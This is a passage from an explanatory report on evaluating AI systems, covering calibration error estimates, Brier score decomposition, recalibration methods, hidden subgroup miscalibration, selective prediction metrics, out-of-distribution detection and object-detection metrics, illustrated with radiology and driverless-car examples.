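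Smooth calibration error avoids the jumps by changing what is measured. Both it and the ECE can be written as the largest possible average of w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)), where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The ECE allows any weights, including −1 at 0.499 and +1 at 0.501. The smooth version requires the weight to change no faster than the output, so these two weights can differ by at most 0.002. In the two-case example, this makes the smooth error about 0.0005. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, write the calculation as a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. They cite earlier work showing that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many test cases halve it. However, the smooth calibration error no longer has the simple meaning of an average gap, and Gopalan and Hu note that it does not extend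 well to more than two classes.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) still measure the average gap, but estimate it on held-out data. They split the test set into five parts and use four to learn whether the true frequency lies above or below each output f(x). On the fifth, they average y − f(x) where the learned direction is up and f(x) − y where it is down, with y being the observed outcome. They repeat this until each part has been held out once. A wrong direction can only lower the expected result, and noise in the outcomes can't influence the direction used to score those outcomes. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true average gap in expectation.

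To test estimators of calibration error, Berta, Braun and colleagues built test sets from the outputs of 176 two-class models and drew new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and scoring overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the draws, while the V-ECE variants overestimated it in 13% to 34%. V-ECE's median estimate was 84% of the true value. With two classes, V-ECE was not significantly more accurate than an ordinary ECE with 15 groups of equal size, but its advantage was clearer with more classes.

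An estimate of calibration error that tends to be too low is useful for showing that a system is miscalibrated, but much less useful for deciding that it is ready for release, because a small value may only mean that the method missed the error.

### Why a calibrated system can be useless

If 5% of scans show a collapsed lung, a system that outputs a 5% probability for every scan is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for triage because it gives every patient the same priority. With an alert threshold of 1%, it would raise an alert for every patient.

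The Brier score exposes such a system. It is the average squared difference between the output and the outcome, (f(x) − y)², and lower is better. If all outputs within each group are identical, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared difference between output and observed frequency, so here a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, and it is higher when a system separates high-risk from low-risk cases. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, and no system can change it.

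Compare the constant 5% with a system that outputs 50% for 100 scans, of which 41 show a collapsed lung, and 1% for 900 scans, of which 9 do (again invented):

| | Constant 5% | Two-level system |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0090 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |

The constant has the better ECE, and the system that found 41 of the 50 patients has the better Brier score. A Brier score of 0 requires complete certainty and no errors. The constant in the table is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.0475, which contradicts the common reading of a score of 0 as perfect calibration. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) describes the score this way.

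The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. The plain absolute difference does not have this property. For an event with a 30% chance, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected absolute difference of 0.42, whereas a forecast of 0% has 0.30. Anyone who selected systems by that measure would favour false certainty.

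The other common proper scoring rule is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the outcome that occurred. It is infinite if the system gave a probability of 0 to something that then happened. One mislabelled scan could therefore decide a comparison between systems, even though such a heavy penalty may seem suitable for a safety-critical system.

The Brier score can also understate serious calibration errors when targets are rare. If the system outputs 0.8% and the true rate is 2%, the reliability term is only 0.00014, although the same error doubled the hospital's costs. A good overall score therefore doesn't replace a calibration check near the threshold.

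### Repairing the confidence

Recalibration adjusts a finished system's outputs without retraining it. The developer fits the adjustment on labelled cases that the model was not trained on, and needs another set to test the result.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. The raw scores of 2 and 0 that gave a confidence of 0.88 become 1 and 0 at T = 2, for a confidence of 0.73. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. *probly* (2026), a description of an uncertainty toolkit, explains that top-1 accuracy doesn't change because the highest score stays the highest. Alerts can still change if the operating threshold is a fixed probability. With T = 0.8, an output of 1.1% falls to about 0.4%, and a hospital with a threshold of 1% no longer receives that alert.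 The hospital has to measure misses and false alarms again after temperature scaling.

With two classes, temperature scaling always leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged. If only 20% of those cases have the target, no temperature can correct the error. Platt scaling can, because it fits both a multiplier, A, and a shift, B. The new probability is 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)), where s is the difference between the two raw scores. With A = 1 and B = −1.39, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case without the shift, and gives its main limitation as the assumption that miscalibration is of the same kind at every confidence level.

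Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of targets never falls as the model's output rises. It sorts the cases by output and, wherever the observed frequency falls as the output rises, merges neighbouring groups and averages their frequencies. For example, observed frequencies of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% in four equally large groups become 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%. The method can fit a calibration curve of almost any rising shape, but it gives the same value to some cases that the model ranked differently. If the lowest step contains no targets, it outputs a probability of exactly 0, which is dangerous for a hospital that acts on probabilities of 1% or more.

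An isotonic fit is more flexible than a one-number adjustment but needs far more data. With 500 cases and a true accuracy of 88%, the one-number adjustment pools all the cases and has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. An isotonic fit with 20 steps has only about 25 cases per step, so the error at each step is about 6.5 points. Rare targets increase the data needed for every method. Measuring a true frequency of 1% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 scans with outputs in the range being checked.

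*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model and one dataset. For two classes, Platt scaling and two closely related methods did best. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with sloping lines, and methods based on grouping often improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. Applying Platt scaling to probabilities instead of raw scores or log-odds, as *CalArena* did to match a popular software library, degraded the outputs on its largest two-class benchmark. That benchmark used older models on tabular data, and no method reliably beat leaving the outputs unchanged. Recalibration usually helped image models, but only 13 of the two-class experiments involved images.

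The comparison used the change in Brier score instead of the ECE because the easiest way to bring the ECE close to zero is to replace every output with the base rate, which destroys all the information. An adjustment can't improve a system's ability to separate cases, so any gain in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

Temperature scaling became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that calibration had worsened as classification error fell. Networks were then generally overconfident, and a single temperature was often the most effective remedy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models were underconfident on familiar kinds of data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced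 ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On four sets of medical images, a network's design mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. A buyer therefore can't infer from a model's age or accuracy whether it will be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* also found that recalibration can make calibration worse when conditions change severely.

Other failures have more specific causes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a case where temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.093 to 0.144, because the language model wrote out its probabilities and used only a few distinct values. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.007. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that fitting to one label per case fails where people truly disagree about the answer. If five of ten radiologists see a collapsed lung,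 a confidence of 0.95 is hard to justify even if the prediction matches the official label.

Changing the temperature does not correct wrong answers. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a higher temperature reduced one language model's calibration error on yes-or-no questions but hardly changed its AUROC, the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one.

### Miscalibration hidden in subgroups

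All these repairs treat inputs with the same confidence alike. Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 200 X-rays, half from a fixed scanner and half from a portable one. If it is right on 90 of the first hundred and 70 of the second, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. Grouping the X-rays by confidence can't reveal that the system is underconfident on the fixed scanner and overconfident on the portable one, and a function of confidence alone can't correct both errors. If a hospital uses the portable scanner for its sickest patients, the system is overconfident where mistakes could do the most harm.

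Testers who know which groups might differ can draw a separate reliability diagram for each. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups that nobody had named in advance. They tested 12 language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets of multiple-choice questions and one in which the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

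For each question, the researchers subtracted the confidence from the outcome. They then trained a small network on the language model's internal representations of the questions to place those with similar calibration errors close together. For each new question, they averaged the errors of nearby training examples to get a local estimate of the calibration error. They classed questions with estimates below −0.05 as overconfident and those with estimates above 0.05 as underconfident. They measured a smoothed calibration error for each group on test data not used in training, and compared the worse group with the whole test set.

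In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the error in the worse group exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those groups contained 41% of the test questions on average. Several other combinations had almost no such gap.

A search through so many possible groups may find a bad one by luck. To check this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in the training and validation data, which removes any real pattern, left the test labels intact, and repeated the whole search. They did this 20 times for each of six combinations. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, the real gap was 0.124 and the average shuffled gap was 0.025. For Qwen3-8B on the reply preferences, they were 0.135 and 0.063, so the search produced nearly half the gap even when there was no real pattern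 to find.

This is good evidence that hidden groups exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are, because the researchers chose six combinations that had already shown moderate or large differences. Shuffling also destroys the ordinary relation between confidence and accuracy, which a reliability diagram would show without any search. A stricter test would shuffle outcomes only among questions with similar confidence. The recalibration results partly make up for the lack of such a test. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall, but they were less consistent within the discovered groups and often worsened confidence on questions where it had been accurate. A correction based on the local estimates reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident groups. All 12 models were base models, without the further training that turns a language model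 into an assistant, so the figures may not carry over to deployed products.

### What a calibration report should contain

- **The quantity tested:** the probability of a particular target or the confidence in the chosen class, for which software version and under which operating conditions. For an object detector, also the rule for counting a reported box as right.
- **The data:** the number of independent cases and of real targets, and confirmation that training, recalibration and testing used separate cases.
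- **A reliability diagram** with points at the mean confidence, the number of cases in each group and error bars, plus an enlarged view around the operating threshold.
- **The ECE** with the number of groups and the rule for forming them, the result under at least one other grouping, and the amounts due to overconfidence and underconfidence.
- **The ECE that chance would produce.** The tester can keep the system's outputs, draw random outcomes at exactly those probabilities and recompute the ECE many times.
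- **An estimate that does not depend on grouping**, such as the smooth calibration error or V-ECE, with a note if it tends to be too low.
- **The Brier score** next to the score of a constant base-rate forecast, and the AUROC.
- **Any recalibration:** the method, the number of cases used to fit it, the Brier score before and after, and new miss and false alarm rates at the threshold.
- **Results for subgroups** chosen before the test, with the number of cases in each. If the tester searched for subgroups, the report should include the same search on shuffled labels.

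## Testing whether a system notices its own errors and unfamiliar inputs

A hospital that has tested an AI system's calibration knows how often outputs with a given confidence are wrong. It doesn't yet know whether the system gives wrong outputs lower confidence than correct ones, which matters if a radiologist has time to check only some of the scans. It also doesn't know what the system does with a scan unlike anything in its training data.

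### Withholding doubtful outputs

In selective prediction, a system withholds its least confident outputs and leaves those cases to a person or a fallback, much as a language model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system does not withhold, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

Suppose the X-ray classifier produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a radiologist has time for 200 scans, so coverage is 80%. Two ways of scoring confidence, one sharp and one blunt, pick different scans for her (all numbers invented):

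| | Sharp score | Blunt score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 800 accepted outputs | 20 | 70 |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| Errors among the 200 withheld outputs | 80 | 30 |
| Confidence of every accepted output | 0.975 | 0.9125 |
| Confidence of every withheld output | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but the blunt one leaves 70 errors unchecked, and picking 200 scans at random would leave about 80.

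The AUROC here is the probability that a random right output has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The sharp score gives the higher confidence to 780 of the 900 right outputs and the lower to 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so the right output has higher confidence with probability 780/900 × 80/100, or 0.69. The two tie with probability 0.28, and adding half of that to 0.69 gives an AUROC of 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

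Lowering the threshold lets more outputs through, which raises coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Both curves end at 10%, the classifier's overall error rate, at full coverage. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors below every correct output, so the risk would stay at 0 up to 90% coverage.

A classifier's accuracy limits what any confidence score can achieve. If a share a of all answers is right and the system accepts a share c of them, the accuracy of the accepted answers cannot exceed a/c (or 1, if that is smaller). *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Eight small language models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. Even if a hospital accepted only the most confident tenth of the answers, and confidence ranked them perfectly,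 at most 46% of the accepted answers would be right. A hospital that needs 50% accuracy at this acceptance rate would need a better model, because no confidence score could get these models there.

Recalibration seldom helps either. If an adjustment keeps the outputs in the same order, the system still withholds the same 200 scans, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Temperature scaling can reorder confidences only when there are more than two classes, and even then the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left their selective prediction almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the order the most.

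### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers who compare many scores usually want one number for the whole curve, most commonly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC averages selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts far too much weight on a few very confident errors.

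Selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so an error raises it most when few outputs have been accepted. If the most confident output is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and falls to 50%, 33% and 25% as the next three outputs, all correct, are accepted. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the exact weight of an error in that area, −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with equal or lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69. One at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, and the weight has no upper limit.

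Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all outputs instead of by the accepted ones. At 80% coverage, the sharp score then has a "generalized risk" of 20/1,000, or 2%. The area under this new curve (AUGRC) is the average share of all cases that end as unnoticed errors, and an error's weight is simply G. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

That gives 0.020 for the sharp score and 0.045 for the blunt one. Random scores would get 0.050 and a perfect score 0.005.

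The two areas can disagree about which score is better. Take ten outputs, two of them wrong, and rank them from most to least confident (again invented):

| | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| AURC | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The right-hand column has a better AURC but a worse AUROC. Traub and colleagues found the same disagreement in real data. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, made at very high confidence, accounted for most of the worsening in AURC, and those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores across six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

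This is a good argument against using AURC to rank methods in general, but preferring the right-hand column can be reasonable. A hospital that automates only the clearest 30% of cases would let through no errors with the right-hand column and one error in three with the left. Between 50% and 90% coverage, though, the left-hand column lets through half as many errors. Traub and colleagues recommend using selective risk at the chosen threshold for a particular application, and AUGRC for developing and comparing methods.

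Later work has not settled on one measure. Zhou and colleagues keep AURC, treat it as an error rate in which examples have unequal weights that average 1, and show that it can be estimated well from samples. In *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), a comparison of two selective methods gave the same ranking under AURC and AUGRC. By its formula, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does when they are all attached to the same classifier, because accuracy is then fixed. It adds information beyond AUROC only when the methods being compared also give different answers.

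Neither AURC nor AUGRC distinguishes a miss from a false alarm if it only counts errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC, and the same selective risk at every coverage, even when their errors differ in how much harm they do. It extends the result to every measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong outputs. At the invented hospital, which treats a miss as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 20 errors that the sharp score doesn't catch could do from 20 to 1,980 units of harm, depending on how many are misses. AUGRC can use the harm of each error instead of a plain error count, but somebody has to supply those values.

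### Which scores find errors

Simple scores can work well for detecting a classifier's errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and compared several ways of ranking its errors. The highest softmax value had an AUROC of 0.923, as did entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes. The distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. Combining all three signals gave 0.881, which was lower than softmax or entropy alone.

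Gogulapati then used a separate set of images to choose thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, with 95% confidence. Because the procedure considered 315 threshold rules at once, each rule had to pass a stricter test. A rule with no observed errors needed 171 accepted images to support the 5% limit, compared with 59 if it were the only rule tested. A weak ranking does poorly on such a test because errors appear before it has accepted enough images. With 250 labelled images, neither the distance nor the three-signal combination could support the limit at any threshold. With 1,000, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The study is limited evidence because it used one network, one training run and undistorted images, and the guarantee holds only while new images come from the same population.

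*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a larger comparison, found the same ranking. It tested many scores on two families of image networks, and simple probability scores were best at finding errors in both.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested error detection in medical segmentation, in which a model outlines organs and other structures. It used five models trained on different parts of the data and measured how much their outlines disagreed. On CT and MRI scans from outside sources, this disagreement identified poor outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, better than the entropy of a single model. A person who reviewed the 20% most uncertain structures would have caught 75% of one version's failures and 81% of the other's. But the two versions missed 75 and 88 structures entirely, and no score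 flagged any of these, because the scores apply only to structures the model has outlined.

### When no answer on the list is right

A score can be useful for judging the top answer but poor for detecting that every available answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues explain this by splitting each candidate answer's score into a part shared by all candidates for that case and a part specific to that candidate. Suppose one patient's two leading diagnoses score 9.0 and 8.9, and another's score 5.0 and 3.0. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 0.1 and 2.0, so the second patient has a clearer leading diagnosis despite the lower top score. The subtraction removes the shared part, which may reflect only how many symptoms the doctor recorded.

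Exomiser, a diagnostic tool already in clinical use, ranked the right answer first in 13.3% of ultra-rare disease cases. Among the tenth of cases with the largest gap between the top two scores, this rose to 29.0%, whereas the top score alone could not be used to select cases. However, the gap cancels out whatever the candidates' scores have in common, and that shared part can reveal that nothing on the list fits. When Jiang and colleagues removed relevant documents from a collection of scientific abstracts, so that some searches had no right answer, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting those searches. They also prove that unlabelled scores alone cannot show whether switching from the top score to the gap will help, so labelled cases are needed.

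A classifier faces the same difficulty when an input belongs to none of its classes. If someone gives the X-ray model a picture of a hand, "collapsed lung" and "clear" are both wrong, even if one scores much higher than the other.

### How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute an extra score for each input. They differ in what they compute the score from.

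Output-based detectors use the classifier's final scores. The simplest one flags an input if its highest softmax value is low. Softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, so in a two-class system, raw scores of 12 and 10 give the same highest value, 0.88, as scores of 2 and 0. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs get low raw scores for every class.

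Distance-based detectors look one step earlier, at the features, the list of numbers from which the network computes its raw scores. The Mahalanobis detector records the average features μ of each class in the training data and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For a new input with features h, it computes

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

for each class and keeps the smallest result. The matrix puts deviations on a common scale. A shift of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25, while the same shift in an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples instead.

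Density-based detectors use a separate generative model, trained to estimate how probable each input is under the training data. They flag inputs whose estimated probability is low.

### One true alarm in 54

Testers usually report a detector's AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is closer to how a detector is used in practice. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measures what share of familiar inputs it also flags.

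Many papers report "FPR@95", the share of foreign inputs that a system accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. These papers treat familiar inputs as the positive cases, so the figure is a miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. A reader who takes it for a false alarm rate will misjudge staff workload.

Neither measure reflects how rare foreign inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. Among a million inputs:

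- 1,000 are foreign, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are familiar, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are true, or about 1 in 54. A hospital that takes 200 scans a day would get about ten alarms a day, but only one true alarm about every five days. To make half the alarms true, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its current rate. A test with equal numbers of familiar and foreign images would have shown a precision of 95%.

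### Uncertain, unusual and foreign

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, argues that treating uncertain answers or unusual features as signs of a foreign input measures the wrong thing, which better thresholds cannot fix. It argues this because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes from each other, not what separates them from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice.

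One experiment used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The features it produced for pictures of dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" made errors on hard test sets. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect with the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on images from across the internet. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features.

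Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar images the system would receive.

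Models' uncertainty did not reliably indicate whether an image was unfamiliar. Photographs that show several objects are normal in ImageNet, but models are often unsure how to label them, and the AUROC for telling them from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. Models were also at least as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models, output-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

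A density model flags inputs that are improbable under the training data, but a low probability doesn't establish that another source is more likely. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would flag only high values and have an AUROC of 0.92. Li and colleagues use this example to show that improving a density model can make detection worse, and they saw the same effect with the features of a real network.

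Adding an "other" class to catch unfamiliar inputs worked only when the "other" examples in training resembled the unfamiliar inputs in the test. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

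### How well the detectors hold up

The best reply to critics of these detectors is that a detector can measure an imperfect stand-in and still be useful, and that some poor results came from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as foreign, but the training data had included them, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911, and it was 0.82 to 0.89 on three other classes held out in the same way. However, an audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets found no other cases of this mistake. The corrected tests also partly support the critics, because a classifier with labelled foreign examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples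 matched it.

How well a detector works depends heavily on how difficult the foreign images are. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly filed under one of its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled "electric ray". At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the best detector on an ordinary classifier accepted 64.4% of these foreign ones. With one strong network, the share accepted was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set. The test is severe because people had already mistaken these photographs for familiar classes, and a hospital whose foreign inputs are mostly images of hands and knees can expect better results. But if its foreign inputs were as hard as these photographs and made up 1 input in 1,000, then at the same threshold only about 1 alarm in 141 would be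 true.

Detectors can perform much worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had not seen examples of unfamiliar inputs had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. At best, the detectors achieved 37% of the possible improvement over withholding predictions at random.

No detector of unfamiliar inputs is best in every case. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The best detector depended on how the classifier had been trained, and training methods that raised accuracy above the standard 76% tended to make detection slightly worse. A detector that passed with one version of a model therefore needs retesting with the next, even if the new version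 is more accurate.

In experiments by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, detectors based on the gap between classes did best on convolutional networks when foreign images resembled familiar ones, and distance-based detectors caught up as the images differed more. The researchers also predicted a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, without any foreign data. The shortlist cut the performance shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the single strongest detector. That figure counts only the best detector on each shortlist, so a developer would still have to pick one.

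The evidence supports Li and colleagues' main point that no detector built only from familiar data can be trusted to catch every kind of unfamiliar input. But it doesn't justify abandoning detectors for foreign inputs that someone can describe and collect. Canal and colleagues note that "out-of-distribution" is ill-defined until someone specifies the kind of change. Unlike a requirement to flag "anything unusual", a requirement to flag hands, knees and side-view chest scans is testable, and a developer can train a separate classifier on examples of each.

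### Choosing by the input and the action

A faint collapse on an image from a familiar scanner is hard to detect, but it isn't an unfamiliar input. The system should use an error score to refer such cases to a radiologist, and a plain probability score is a sensible first choice.

A clear scan from a new scanner is unfamiliar to the classifier but may not be hard to classify. If the classifier still reads such scans correctly, withholding them wastes the radiologist's time, and it is better to test the classifier on the new scanner. Training a model to be unsure about anything unusual can also reduce its accuracy on inputs like these. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, such training improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

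A hand X-ray given to a chest classifier is unfamiliar, and none of the classifier's labels are correct for it. A second chest classifier would have the same problem, so the system should reject the image and ask for the correct scan. If a camera sends a black frame, somebody has to repair the camera.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how burdensome the response is. If 1 alarm in 54 is true, responding to every alarm makes sense only if the harm averted outweighs the burden of 54 responses. A second look at a scan may meet that condition. A driverless car that checked its camera once a second, with a false alarm rate of 5%, would raise about 180 false alarms an hour. It could record them all for later study, but it could not brake for each one.

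## Measuring object detection at the setting that will be used

An object detector in a car outputs any number of boxes per image, each with a class and a confidence, so a tester first has to decide which box belongs to which pedestrian. A chest classifier doesn't need this step because it gives one answer per scan, which the tester can compare directly with the truth. The detector's counts of misses and false alarms depend on how the tester matches boxes to pedestrians. They also depend on the operating threshold, because the car ignores boxes with confidence below it.

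### Matching boxes to objects

Most tests compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If they are also offset vertically by 2 pixels, they share 64 pixels and cover 136, and the IoU drops to 0.47.

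Testers commonly count a box as right if its class is correct and its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5. They go through the boxes from most to least confident and allow each object only one match, so a second box on the same pedestrian is a false box. Any object left unmatched is a miss.

Testers measure a pedestrian detector's false alarms by false boxes per image or by precision. The false alarm rate used for classifiers doesn't work for detectors because it divides by the number of negative cases, and an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent.

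### One score for every threshold

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, or 1 minus the miss rate. Suppose an image shows five pedestrians and a detector outputs six boxes (all numbers invented):

| Confidence | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | Right | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | False | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.75 | 0.6 |
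| 0.50 | False | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | Right | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. In this example, each pedestrian the detector found contributes the precision in the row where it was found, and the one the detector never found contributes 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0)/5, or 0.68. Benchmarks then average AP over the classes, and often also over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

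A car with a threshold of 0.6 would find three of the five pedestrians and react to one false box. With a threshold of 0.3, it would find four and react to two false boxes. The AP is 0.68 in both cases because it covers the whole list.

Very different detectors can also have the same AP. A detector that finds only half of all pedestrians, with no false boxes, has an AP of 0.5. A detector that finds every pedestrian but adds one false box for each, spread evenly through its ranking, also has an AP of 0.5.

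AP also can't help anyone choose a threshold, because extra boxes at the bottom of the list never lower it. If the detector in the table added 100 boxes with very low confidence, and only the last of them was right, its AP would rise to 0.69. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that a detector called ATSS output 86 boxes per image on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with about 7 labelled objects each. A sensible threshold left about 6. AP is still a reasonable way to compare detectors before their use is known, but it doesn't measure how well a detector performs in a car that runs it at one setting.

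### Calibration of boxes

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy is another quantity that a detector lacks. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, replaced it with precision: of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, 90 should be right. Their detection calibration error (D-ECE) is

D-ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) × |precision − mean confidence|.

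They chose precision instead of recall because a missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score to calibrate. They also found that the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears.

D-ECE adds information that AP lacks. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that RetinaNet and FCOS had the same AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated.

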